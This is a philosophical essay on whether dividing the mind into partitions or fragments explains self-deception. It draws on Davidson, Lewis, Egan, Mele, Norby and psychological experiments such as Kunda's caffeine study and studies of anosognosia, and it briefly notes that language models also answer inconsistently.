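# Whether fragmentation explains self-deception or merely redescribes inconsistency

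## What is self-deception, and why divide the mind to explain it?

Self-deception is holding a false belief because one's desires have biased how one treats the evidence. Stock examples are the parent who still believes that a child takes no drugs and the patient who believes that nothing is seriously wrong, both despite good evidence to the contrary. Most philosophers accept that this happens, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), they disagree about nearly everything else, including the definition. They dispute whether self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves, and whether self-deceivers also believe, at some level, the truth they avoid. Some philosophers who think self-deceivers do believe the truth divide the mind into compartments, with the true belief in one and the comforting false belief in another.

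Alfred Mele's *Real Self-Deception* (1998) describes a husband, Sam, who has believed for many years that his wife, Sally, would never have an affair. His evidence used to be good. Sally obviously adored him, showed no sexual interest in other men, condemned adultery and was happy at home. Recently, though, she has been coming home late from work about two nights a week, and she often finds excuses to go out alone after dinner. A close friend has told Sam that Sally has been seen with a certain Mr. Jones at a theatre and in a local lounge. Sam still believes that she would never have an affair, and he is wrong.

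Mele stipulates that the evidence against Sally is of middling strength. If it were much weaker, Sam's belief would hardly count as self-deception, and if it were much stronger, he could not sustain the belief. Middling evidence leaves him room to reason, for instance, that a woman with a lover would hide the fact, so Sally's public evenings with Jones are evidence of her innocence. A husband who had heard nothing about Jones would also be mistaken, but nobody would call him self-deceived. The difference, as Van Leeuwen (2013) explains in *Self-Deception*, is that self-deceivers have the intelligence and information to get the matter right, but a motive leads them to the opposite belief.

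### Two puzzles

The word "self-deception" suggests a model in which one person deceives another. Mele finds two assumptions in this model. The first is that, by definition, A deceives B into believing something only if A knows, or at least truly believes, that it is false, and A causes B to believe it. The second is that deception is by definition intentional. Both assumptions seem harmless when a swindler deceives a customer, but each produces a puzzle when Sam deceives himself.

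The static puzzle is how anyone can believe a proposition and its negation, p and not-p, at the same time. As deceiver, Sam must believe that Sally is unfaithful, and as victim, he must believe that she is faithful. The claim that self-deceivers hold both beliefs is called the dual-belief requirement. Some philosophers hold that the nature of belief rules out holding both.

Self-deception seems impossible partly because it is described loosely. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Donald Davidson gives the example of a man who is going bald. If we say that the man believes he is bald and also does not believe it, we contradict ourselves. If we say that he believes the single proposition "I am bald and I am not bald", we credit him with a thought so absurd that, in Davidson's view, nothing he could say or do would justify the attribution. But he may have one belief that he is bald and another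 that he is not, as long as he does not put the two together, and we can say so without contradiction. We then need to explain how he keeps them apart.

The dynamic puzzle is about the process of self-deception. If people do intentionally only what they do knowingly, then Sam, in intentionally deceiving himself, knows that he is getting himself to believe a falsehood. That knowledge ought to ruin the attempt, just as a confidence trick fails on a victim who knows exactly what the trickster is doing. Perhaps Sam could avoid having a strategy, but then it is unclear how he would succeed.

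A few philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible. Mele instead rejects both assumptions and offers a deflationary account, which needs neither a hidden true belief nor an intention to deceive oneself. Other philosophers spread the deception out over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal dealings and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators come a year later, she has forgotten the scheme, and she reads the diary and believes it. She never holds both beliefs at once. This may well be right about the official, but Sam has not forgotten the late evenings or what his friend told him, and more evidence may arrive any night. Philosophers who want to say that someone like Sam is both deceiver and deceived have to divide his mind at a single time.

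### Davidson's partition

Davidson had a wider reason for dividing the mind. Ordinarily, a thought that causes another thought or an action is also a reason for it. If a thirsty woman goes to the kitchen because she believes there is water there, her thirst and her belief both cause her action and make sense of it. In irrational thinking, a thought causes something without being a reason for it. Davidson imagines a young man who believes he has well-turned calves because he wishes he had them. His wish causes the belief but is not evidence for it.

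Davidson observes that one person's thought often causes another person's thought without being a reason for it. Someone who wants a neighbour to come into the garden grows a beautiful flower there, and the neighbour craves a closer look and walks in. The gardener's desire caused the neighbour's craving, but it was not the neighbour's reason for anything, and the neighbour may never have known of it. Davidson proposes that the same thing can happen in a single mind if that mind has parts, each more consistent than the whole, which affect one another as causes. A division into parts that act on one another somewhat as separate agents do is called a partition.

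Davidson's example of self-deception is Carlos, who is about to take a driving test he has already failed twice. His instructor has been discouraging, and Carlos has only his acquaintance with the examiner and faith in his own charm in his favor. He sees that the evidence as a whole points to failure. This thought is painful, so he has a motive to make himself expect to pass. He acts on it, perhaps by looking for encouraging signs or by pushing the discouraging ones into the background, and in the end he believes that he will pass. But he is still aware of the evidence against this belief. Davidson insists that the self-deceiver keeps this awareness in core cases, because it motivates the effort to believe otherwise and sustains that effort as long as memory and reality threaten the pleasant belief.

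The boundary in Carlos's mind shuts out a principle he otherwise follows, that one should believe what one's total evidence best supports. In the extreme case it also shuts out the belief that he will fail. That belief can still cause things, but it no longer counts as a reason on the other side. This deals with the static puzzle because the opposed beliefs lie on different sides of the boundary. To address the dynamic puzzle, Davidson distinguishes self-deception from lying to oneself. A liar must intend that the hearer not notice this very intention, and nobody could do that to himself. To deceive himself, Carlos needs only to intend to bring about a belief.

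Philosophers disagree about how much a part of the mind must resemble a person. Davidson thinks it need resemble one very little. He denies that a division needs "a little agent" inside it, and he lets the parts overlap, because parts that hold contradictory beliefs about a driving test must share many ordinary beliefs about tests. David Pears, by contrast, makes the deceiving part a separate centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty treats it as a fairly independent sub-agent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Such views assume a lot, since, as Van Leeuwen points out, a deceiving subsystem would need the goal of deceiving, a belief contrary to the one it instils, a way of passing information to the main system, and knowledge of what the main system already knows. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, also describe a threat of regress, which they take from Sissela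 Bok: if the little selves can deceive themselves too, each of them will need dividing as well.

Commentators disagree about how to classify Davidson. Van Leeuwen groups him with those who think one part of the mind deceives another, while Baghramian and Nicholson group him with those who think the mind's divisions only keep beliefs apart. His wording gives some support to both. But on any reading, something in one part of Carlos's mind causes and sustains a belief in another part, and it does so because Carlos wants something.

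### Lewis's street and railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis divided belief for a different purpose. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, yet people with inconsistent beliefs do not believe everything. Lewis used himself as an example. He had believed that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The three beliefs cannot all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south are at least 50 degrees apart.

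Lewis explained that his beliefs had fallen into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments were active in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the direction of the street, another contained his belief about the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two ran parallel. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed their conjunction or drew wild conclusions from it. As soon as the fragments came together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

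Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how a man with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, but along the tracks if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them. Egan made up these details and isn't reporting what Lewis did, but most people who have learned a town bit by bit will recognise the condition.

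This case is a problem for any unified account, on which a single belief state guides all of a subject's behaviour. If that state is consistent, it must leave out at least one of the three beliefs, and then some of the man's behaviour goes unexplained. Saying that he changes his mind on the way to the station does not help, because he has both dispositions all along. While he stands on Nassau Street, it is already true that he would point the other way on the train.

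Letting the single state be inconsistent, so that it can contain all three beliefs, does not repair the unified account. Egan's argument for this is the most important step in the case for fragments. If a contradictory picture of Princeton guided everything Lewis did, he should behave strangely everywhere, if we can make sense of how he should behave at all. Believing that the street both does and does not run east–west, he might give up or choose directions at random. Instead, he points without hesitation in each place, just as a man with a consistent map would, though the map differs from place to place. The unified account goes wrong in assuming that all of his beliefs guide his actions all of the time.

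Fragmentation drops this assumption. On this view, a believer's information is divided into fragments, each internally consistent, and only some of them guide behaviour at a time. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's image of belief as an atlas, in which the believer steers by different maps at different times. Lewis's atlas has one map for the train, on which Nassau Street and the railway both run north–south, and another for Nassau Street, on which both run east–west.

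The maps need not contradict each other. When Egan's Lucille is asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she says she does not know, but when asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Another of Egan's characters loses the television picture in a power cut and goes upstairs to check his email, although he knows that the computer runs on the same electricity. In both cases the person has the information, but it is available for one purpose and not for another.

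In none of these people does one part of the mind act on another. This separates fragmentation from partition, though both views divide the mind and allow the divisions to overlap. Fragmentation offers an answer to the static puzzle: Sam could have one fragment according to which Sally is faithful and another according to which she is not. But it doesn't address the dynamic puzzle. Lewis had nothing at stake in the direction of Nassau Street, so his example cannot explain why Sam's mind should divide just where the truth would hurt.

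### Does "two fragments" explain anything?

In Mele's story, Sam does nothing that points to a second belief. Those who think he has one usually add conduct that does. Mele mentions the claim that self-deceivers like Sam sincerely assure their friends that a spouse is faithful, yet treat the spouse with distrust. Mele's entry *Self-deception* (1998) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a parallel case in which Edna believes her husband is faithful but has grown cool towards him and regularly asks where he has been. If Sam behaved this way, Mele would say that he may merely suspect that Sally is unfaithful. A fragmentationist would say that one fragment guides what Sam tells his friends and another guides how he treats his wife.

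Aaron Norby objects that fragmentation merely redescribes inconsistent behaviour. "Sam has two fragments" would then mean only that Sam sometimes acts as if Sally were faithful and sometimes as if she were not, and it would rule out no further behaviour. Defenders of divided minds have given this objection some support. Davidson writes that introspection does not discover the boundaries he draws within the mind, and he calls them "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality coherently. Egan grants that a theorist who may switch fragments as often as he likes can fit any behaviour.

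Lewis's case suggests that fragmentation may do more than redescribe inconsistency, because a fragment holds many beliefs together, along with whatever follows from them. On the train, Lewis should therefore be ready to say that Nassau Street runs north–south too, which we couldn't learn from a list of the directions he points in when asked for north. Likewise, if Sam is guided at home by a fragment that includes the belief that Sally is unfaithful, then at home he should also treat her excuses as lies and Jones as a rival. If he were cold to Sally but believed all her excuses, it would be hard to say that such a fragment was guiding him.

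Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also answer the same question in opposite ways. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a superficial change of wording can be enough to make a model's performance collapse. Researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which they can't do with Sam. Weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects the next. Internal activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights while it processes a particular text; the term is unrelated to a fragment's being active. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to tell true statements from false ones. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

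## Can self-deception be explained without compartments?

Mele thinks self-deception can be explained without compartments. On his deflationary account, Sam has a single, false belief about Sally's fidelity, and no part of him knows the truth. He keeps the belief because his wish for it to be true distorts how he handles the evidence.

### How a wish biases belief

People handle evidence badly even when they have nothing at stake, and Mele gives four examples from psychology. People notice and recall vivid information more readily than dull information. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may suppose that far more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter. When they test a hypothesis, they look more often for cases that confirm it than for cases that refute it. They also look for causes and tend to stay with the first explanation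 they find. These biases are unintended, and Mele calls them "cold" because they can operate without any desire.

His central claim is that a desire can trigger these cold biases and steer them in one direction. Because Sam wants Sally to be faithful, a kind word at breakfast may strike him more vividly than her absence after dinner. He will then recall the kind word more easily. Innocent explanations will occur to him before guilty ones, and once he has an innocent explanation, he will look for evidence that confirms it.

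Mele describes four ways this can happen. In negative misinterpretation, a desire leads someone to dismiss evidence he would otherwise see as counting against his belief. Don, whose paper a journal has rejected, decides that the referees misunderstood a complex point. He sees that they were right only when he rereads their comments weeks later. In positive misinterpretation, a desire leads someone to take contrary evidence as support. Sid wants Roz to love him, so when she refuses to go out with him and reminds him of her steady boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. Selective attention keeps unwelcome evidence out of mind. In selective evidence-gathering, someone finds obscure support for a favoured belief but misses obvious objections to it.

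All four could help Sam keep believing that Sally is faithful. He has already turned her public evenings with Jones into evidence of her innocence. He may suggest a harmless reason for her late nights and let her agree to it, unintentionally getting her to help him deceive himself. His attention may shift to something else whenever the subject comes up. Even if he sets out to investigate impartially, his wish may lead him to find obscure evidence of her fidelity and miss evidence against it that is much easier to find.

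Mele then gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for self-deception. Someone who comes to believe p is self-deceived in doing so if

1. the belief is false;
2. the person treats evidence that bears on p, or seems to, in a way that motive has biased;
3. this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal, "nondeviant" way; and
4. the evidence the person has at the time supports not-p more strongly than p.

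Sam held his belief before the evidence turned against it, so his biased treatment of the evidence sustains the belief rather than producing it. Neither the static nor the dynamic puzzle arises for someone who meets these conditions.

Mele does not claim that every self-deceiver meets all four conditions. If someone searches so selectively that his evidence favours the false belief, Mele would still call him self-deceived. The third condition is the least clear. In a commentary on Mele's article, Robert Audi imagines someone who wants to believe that a plane crashed through mechanical failure and looks for people who think so. He meets Eva, who instead believes it was a bomb and convinces him with a good argument. In fact the cause was mechanical. His biased search has led him to a false belief against the balance of his evidence, yet he is hardly self-deceived. Mele replies that the search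 caused the belief by an abnormal route. That seems right, but he defers the question of what makes a route normal.

### The caffeine experiment

The evidence for motivated bias that Mele finds especially persuasive comes from an experiment the psychologist Ziva Kunda published in 1987. In it, 75 female and 86 male undergraduates read an article on the dangers of caffeine for women. According to the article, caffeine raises the concentration of a substance called cAMP in the breast and so causes fibrocystic disease, whose advanced stages are associated with breast cancer. The students then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were of these connections.

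Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot were, if anything, slightly more convinced than men who consumed little, which helps to rule out the explanation that coffee drinkers simply know something reassuring about coffee. When the article described only modest hazards, the two groups of women did not differ. This suggests that the threat made the difference. The threatened women may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. Either way, as Mele says, we need not suppose that they intended to protect a belief, or that they first found the article convincing and then talked themselves out of it.

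The effect was small, however. Lynch (2012) reports in *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception* that the threatened women averaged about 3 on the six-point scale, and everyone else about 3.5. In a later replication on a nine-point scale, the averages were 5.6 and 6.72. Those gaps are about 10 and 14 per cent of the range of each scale, so Kunda's threatened women were only somewhat more doubtful about the article than everyone else.

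Lynch concludes that a deflationary account should speak of degrees of conviction. On his version, people deceive themselves when they want p to be true, meet evidence they recognise as a challenge to it, treat that evidence with bias because of this desire, and end up noticeably more confident of p than the evidence warrants. Wholehearted belief in what one wants to be true may be rare. Mele can accept this change, since he allows readers who prefer degrees to take "believes that p" as "has a confidence in p above 0.5". Sam may also not need a second belief, because a man who is only 70 per cent confident that his wife is faithful already has considerable doubt to act on.

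### Must self-deceivers know what they are avoiding?

Davidson's Carlos had to be aware that his evidence pointed to failure, because otherwise he would have had no motive to push it away. The psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur, who defend the dual-belief requirement, raise much the same difficulty in their commentary on Mele. They ask how people can find information threatening if they have no belief that contradicts the comforting one. Mele answers that evidence of an affair can threaten a husband even if he does not think it outweighs the evidence of fidelity.

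Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, argues the point with the example of an author who wants a journal to accept his paper. That desire alone would not make him avoid signs of rejection. He must also represent to himself, in some form, that the journal will, or at least might, reject the paper. Porcher seems to be right, but his argument supports only "might", and an author who thinks that a journal might reject his paper does not yet believe that it will. Lynch's version already accounts for this, because his self-deceivers see that the evidence challenges what they want to believe, without drawing the conclusion it warrants.

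People also don't need to intend to deceive themselves. Mele imagines Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father died some months ago. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and she turns her mind away from the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She does both on purpose, because the pictures are pleasant and the other memories hurt. In time she comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her more than anyone else. Her intentional actions led her to deceive herself, but she never intended that result, just as a man who flips a switch and starts an electrical fire need not have intended the fire. William Talbott objects that self-deceivers are too resourceful for this explanation and must be biasing their thinking intentionally, but Mele's explanation seems to be enough for Beth's case.

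### Suspicion or a second belief?

Mele says he does not know whether self-deceivers like Sam speak as if they trust a spouse but act as if they don't. Even if they do, he argues, it would not follow that they believe she is unfaithful. Sam may believe that Sally is faithful and also believe that there is a significant chance he is wrong, just as people buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down.

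How much a suspicion could explain depends on what Sam stands to gain or lose by acting on it. Suppose he would lose an amount C by some act if Sally is faithful and gain an amount G if she is not. If he puts the chance that she is unfaithful at s, the act is worth doing when s × G is greater than (1 − s) × C. At a chance of one in five, the gain must be more than four times the loss. If believing that she is faithful means having a confidence above 0.5, then s must be below 0.5 for Sam to believe it, and an act is worth doing only if the possible gain is greater than the possible loss.

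If Sam merely suspects that Sally is unfaithful, we should therefore expect him to take precautions and ask questions. Asking her where she has been risks little and may reveal a lot, and it makes more sense for a man who is unsure than for one who has made up his mind. Coolness is no evidence of a second belief either, since fear of betrayal can also cause it. But suppose that Sam moved out, or told the children that their parents were separating. That would do great harm if Sally were faithful, and a belief that she is unfaithful would explain it much better than a suspicion would. It still would not be proof, because jealous people sometimes wreck a marriage on a suspicion.

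Lynch proposes a similar test. He measures belief by what people will risk on it, so tasting food is better evidence that someone thinks it safe than saying so. In an example he takes from Tamar Gendler, a man with a terminal diagnosis insists that he is well, yet takes a powerful drug that would cure the illness but harm a healthy person. He risked nothing by denying the illness, but he would have risked his life by refusing the drug if he was ill. Lynch infers that the man knew the truth throughout and was pretending, to himself as well as to others. He calls this escapism, the avoidance of a truth that one knows, and denies that it is self-deception.

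In the usual examples, only the person's words support one belief, and their actions support the other. If the actions are minor precautions, Mele can explain them by a suspicion, and if they involve a serious sacrifice, Lynch will say that the words were a pretence. Defenders of the dual-belief requirement therefore need an example in which someone takes serious risks on the strength of each belief. Suppose that Sam signs his savings over to Sally, knowing that he would lose them in a divorce, and that in the same week he tells the children that she is leaving them for Jones. Neither a suspicion nor a pretence would easily explain both acts.

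Porcher thinks a more familiar example already defeats the suspicion reply. Amélie Rorty's Dr. Androvna is a cancer specialist who ignores or misdescribes her own symptoms, which any beginner would recognise as signs of a late and incurable cancer. She deflects her friends when they try to discuss her condition. Yet she is drawing up a detailed will, though she is young and far from rich. She is also writing effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, though she has never written many letters, and in them she hints at farewells and urges them to visit soon. Mele answers that she believes there is a significant chance that she has cancer.

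Porcher replies that if she believes she is well, her confidence in this must stay above one half, even if it wavers, and that her will and letters show it falling lower. If we let it fall as low as her behaviour requires, we would be crediting her with one belief whenever she acts one way and the opposite belief whenever she acts the other way, which in Porcher's view would explain and predict nothing. He concludes that she is in an "in-between" state, Eric Schwitzgebel's term for cases where it is not quite accurate to say either that someone believes something or that she doesn't. He thinks we should describe in detail what she is disposed to do, say and feel, instead of asking what she really believes.

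The example does not support so strong a conclusion. A modest chance of dying soon is reason enough to write a will, and writing one does little harm if its author turns out to be healthy. The letters are a stranger precaution, but urging an old friend to visit does no great harm either. Androvna's behaviour is compatible with a confidence of, say, 0.6 that she is well. Given her symptoms, that would still be far too high, and on Lynch's version she would be deceiving herself. Being this unsure whether her life is in danger would also explain the strain she is under.

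Michael Losonsky, another commentator on Mele's article, raises a more awkward possibility for him. Losonsky suggests that when we have the time and security to reflect, we may conclude that someone close to us is anorexic, but deny it the moment we are dealing with her from day to day. He adds that this is not belief in a contradiction, because the belief changes with the circumstances. A steady suspicion would not produce this pattern, since a person with one level of doubt should accept the same odds in both settings. Mele responds that inner conflict may be common in self-deception but is not required for it. That preserves his four conditions, but it does not explain why someone's confidence should rise and fall with the setting.

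### Voices and cold water

Two experiments seemed to show dual belief directly. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, counted a person as self-deceived only if they held two contradictory beliefs at the same time, were unaware of one, and had a motive for being unaware of it. They played people recordings of voices and asked whose they were, while measuring the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that comes with sweating. Some people said that their own voice was not theirs, yet their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackeim took the report as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of the other.

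To show that motive was involved, Gur and Sackeim compared people who had experienced failure with people who had experienced success. The failure group more often misidentified their own voices, and the success group more often misidentified the voices of others. This is some evidence that people's feelings about themselves affect what they report hearing. It does not show that those who misidentified their own voices also believed, correctly, that the voices were theirs.

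Mele objects that a skin response is not a belief. The body may react to one's own voice at a lower threshold than it takes to form even an unconscious belief about whose voice it is. He also cites Douglas and Gibbins, who got similar results with the voices of acquaintances. The skin may therefore register only that a voice is familiar, and "this is a familiar voice" does not contradict "this is not my voice". Gibbins and Douglas (1985) argued in *Voice Recognition and Self-Deception*, their reply to Sackeim and Gur, that the data did not require a process of self-deception.

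Sackeim and Gur later objected that if only people's own reports count as evidence of belief, nobody could ever detect an unconscious belief. Mele answered that actions and physiological tests can also be evidence, and that he was disputing only these particular tests. But skin responses are a poor way to tell a hidden belief from a doubt. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes an experiment in which skin conductance was highest when people were actively deceiving, lowest when they were telling the truth, and in between when they were unsure how they had performed. The researchers interpreted the middle result as an unconscious trace of deception, but ordinary uncertainty would explain it just as well.

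The second experiment relied on behaviour. In Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, both before and after physical exercise. They thought they were taking part in a study of athletics (PsyBlog, *Self-Deception In Psychology*, 2023). Before the second trial, the experimenters told some of them that a healthy heart goes with a higher tolerance of cold after exercise, and others that it goes with a lower tolerance. Changing how long they tolerated the cold could not make their hearts healthier, but it could be taken as a sign that their hearts were healthy.

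The students tended to shift their tolerance in whichever direction meant good news, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of those who denied it believed they had not tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had.

Mele grants that many of the students tried, that they had a motive, and that most of the denials were sincere. He says we can explain what they did by supposing only that they wanted a healthy heart and believed that a certain change in tolerance would be a sign of one. Adding a belief that they were trying to produce the sign explains nothing more. He compares them to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love and thinks they would love a successful lawyer. She believes that she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. She is wrong about her motive, but we don't have to suppose that she also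 has a correct belief about it elsewhere in her mind.

Ariela Lazar objects in her commentary that the comparison fails. Ann knows that she is enrolling in law school and is mistaken only about why, whereas Mele's students are supposed not to know what they are doing. Lazar asks how people can shift their tolerance for a reason without recognising, at any level, that they are doing so. Mele replies that a student may think she is reporting unbearable pain for the same reason as before, and not notice what is now moving her to report it earlier or later. This is plausible because the limit of what one can bear is vague. If a student had to press a button after exactly forty seconds, she could hardly press it at sixty without noticing.

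Later experiments support this explanation. In *Self-Deception Requires Vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments with a dot-tracking task to test whether such self-deception depends on imprecision that lets people treat their own actions as things that merely happen to them. In *Effort Denial in Self-Deception*, women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future of their skin, while their judgments of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. The proposed explanation is that people divide their confidence between two possible causes of what they do, their own choice and factors outside their control, and shift it towards whichever suits them. This is a single uncertain state of mind and requires no second, hidden belief.

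### What Mele claims, and what partition costs

Mele concludes that there is "no explanatory need" for conflicting beliefs in either experiment. He does not deny that someone could believe p and not-p at once, or that hidden intentions are possible, and he agrees with Davidson that holding two such beliefs differs from believing their conjunction. He ends his article with a challenge to provide convincing evidence of a self-deceiver who holds both beliefs, and he expects any such person to be an exception.

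Mele argues that the second belief is superfluous, while Norby argues that talk of fragments is empty. These charges are in one way opposed, because Mele can ask for evidence of a second belief only because he thinks the claim is meaningful and that evidence could support it. But as Dennis Krebs and his colleagues point out in their commentary on Mele, showing that one belief could produce Sam's behaviour does not show that Sam has only one.

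Some attempts to meet the challenge were not very strong. Irving Kirsch, for instance, cited hypnosis as an example. Many of the 134 students whose arms stiffened at a hypnotist's suggestion said that they had tried to bend the arm and also that they could have bent it if they had really wanted to. Mele points out that these statements are consistent, as they are when a tennis player says that she tried to win and would have won if she had wanted it more.

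An anonymous referee suggested a better example to Mele. Ann set her watch a few minutes fast, weeks ago, to make herself punctual. When asked the time, she looks at it and says "11:10". When asked whether the watch is right, she remembers and says that it is actually a little earlier. Did she believe both that it was 11:10 and that it was not? Mele suggests that perhaps her memory of setting the watch was not salient when she first answered, so she did not infer that it was earlier than 11:10. Defenders of fragmentation would say nearly the same, that she had the information but it was not available for answering that question. The two sides differ less about Ann than about whether to call her stored information a belief. She also has no motive to be wrong about the time, so even if she held both beliefs, she would not be deceiving herself.

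Self-deception can usually be explained with one belief, so dividing the mind needs further justification, and critics argue that partition creates as many problems as it solves. In David Pears's version, a subsystem forms around the wish for an irrational belief and, being rational itself, stops the main system from remembering that the belief would be irrational. Mark Johnston, as reported in Porcher's *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, asks how such a subsystem gets the abilities it needs to deceive the rest of the person, why it should want to, and whether it supposes that it knows what is best for the other system to believe. Gendler adds that if one part of a person believes an unpleasant truth and is bothered by it, making another part believe the opposite would not seem to relieve the first.

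Porcher cites John Heil's *Going to Pieces* (1993) as the corresponding criticism of Davidson. Johnston's questions have less force against Davidson, who doesn't need a little agent with plans of its own. But a version of the second question still applies, because Davidson has to say why the boundary in Carlos's mind falls between the belief that he will fail and the belief that he will pass. If he answers that Carlos's wish directs his attention away from the bad evidence, then the wish and the attention explain the self-deception, and Mele's account includes both without the boundary.

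### Patients who deny their paralysis

Neil Levy tried to meet Mele's challenge in 2009 with real patients who had anosognosia, in which brain damage leaves people unaware of a disability. He concentrated on people whom a stroke had paralysed on one side, usually the left. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran asked one such patient, Esmerelda, to point at him with her left hand, but it lay motionless in front of her. When he asked whether she was pointing, she said that she had severe arthritis in her shoulder and that it hurt. According to Porcher, Levy argued that some of these patients believe the limb is healthy, also believe or strongly suspect that it is badly impaired, and hold the comforting belief because the other disturbs them.

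There is good evidence that patients hold the comforting belief. Ramachandran offered three patients a choice between a two-handed task with a larger prize and a one-handed task with a smaller one. In 19 trials, they almost always chose the two-handed task. This behaviour counts as evidence by Lynch's standard, because the patients gave up a prize they could have won.

Levy gave four pieces of evidence for the other belief, and Porcher disputes each of them. Running cold water into a patient's ear can temporarily lift anosognosia, and some patients then seem to recognise that they had been aware of the paralysis all along. Porcher suspects that this is hindsight, and adds that the brain can represent an injury without the person believing in it. Levy's next example was a patient with neglect, a disorder in which people do not notice things on one side. She saw two drawings of houses, one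 with flames on the side she neglected, and said that they looked identical, but she reliably preferred to live in the house that was not burning. Porcher answers that neglect is a different disorder from anosognosia, and that being able to guess well falls far short of believing.

Levy also found some patients' denials suspiciously emphatic. One claimed to have tied her shoelaces after failing to, and another said that his paralysed arm was stronger than his good one. Porcher thinks they may simply have been confabulating, or making up a story that they believed. Gentle prompting can bring some patients to admit that the arm is weak or even paralysed. Levy inferred that they had known this all along, but they may only just have learned it. Ramachandran noticed that they seemed untroubled by the admission, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had been avoiding a disturbing belief.

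Levy concluded that patients have "the belief or the strong suspicion" that the limb is impaired. By allowing that they may only suspect it, Levy gives Mele most of what he needs, since Mele never denied that self-deceivers may have suspicions. Porcher objects to the whole method. He argues that when the evidence conflicts, we should not credit someone with two contradictory beliefs, because such a pair explains and predicts nothing.

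That is true if both beliefs guide everything the patient does, but it need not be if each guides her in different circumstances. Porcher mentions this possibility in a footnote on work by Tim Bayne and Jordi Fernández, who cite Lewis for it. A patient might treat her arm as healthy when someone offers her a prize and as paralysed when a doctor questions her patiently. But unless we can predict which belief will guide her in which circumstances, we have only listed what she did on each occasion.

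## Is a fragment only another name for the inconsistency?

A stroke patient who treats her arm as healthy when offered a prize, but as paralysed when a doctor questions her patiently, might have two fragments. Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that we learn nothing by saying so. He agrees that people often fail to use what they believe, but thinks talk of fragments only restates this figuratively.

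His example is a variant of Lewis's. A man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two are parallel. When he gives directions, he sometimes relies on the first two beliefs and sometimes on the third, and he has never had all three in mind at once. Magellan's two compass directions go together, separate from his belief that the streets are parallel, whereas Lewis combined each of his compass directions with the belief that the street and railway were parallel.

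Magellan is a problem for what Norby calls the classical view, on which people are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. He believes that the streets are parallel, but he directs a stranger on the assumption that they cross. He couldn't act in a way that suited all three of his beliefs, because they can't all be true. A fragmentationist would say that his beliefs about compass directions are in one fragment and his belief that the streets are parallel is in another, and that different circumstances activate each. Norby asks what this adds to the description of Magellan we already had.

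### Are fragments parts of memory?

Describing Magellan's mind as fragmented might add a fact about how it stores information, but Norby doubts that psychologists have found any division of the right kind. If we think of beliefs as stored memories, our chance of retrieving one depends on how recently we last retrieved it, how often we have rehearsed it, and whether anything around us serves as a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it at once when given the letters "Sal". Such a cue can bring back one memory without bringing back related ones.

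Psychologists recognise some separate stores of knowledge. Norby mentions evidence that knowledge of animals and knowledge of tools depend on different brain systems. But suppose a woman believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may remind her of what she knows about octopuses without reminding her of what she believes about arachnids. She is in much the same position as Magellan, although all these beliefs are in her store for animals. If fragments explain her inconsistency, that store must itself be divided.

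Norby adds that networks of associated ideas are not fragments either. One idea may call up another only in some contexts. The link may also work in only one direction, whereas sharing a fragment is mutual. For example, octopuses may remind someone of spiders even though spiders do not remind them of octopuses.

These findings suggest a rival explanation of Magellan's behaviour, cue-dependent retrieval, in which he has three memories in a single store. Questions about compass directions cue two of them, questions about getting from one street to the other cue the third, and nobody has yet asked him a question that cues all three.

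The rival explanation works well for some of the fragmentationists' cases. Egan's Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child but immediately agrees that it was Gretl, and Egan says she needs exactly the same information to answer both questions. Sara Aronowitz (2023), reviewing *The Fragmented Mind*, the collection that includes Egan's chapter, disagrees. Asking whether the name was Gretl supplies the name, so Lucille needs less information of her own. Most people would find that question easier, which suggests that the difference lies partly in the questions and not only in how Lucille's mind is organised. The letters "Sal" help for the same reason. Lewis's case is harder to explain this way, because sitting on a train gave him no evidence that the railway ran north–south.

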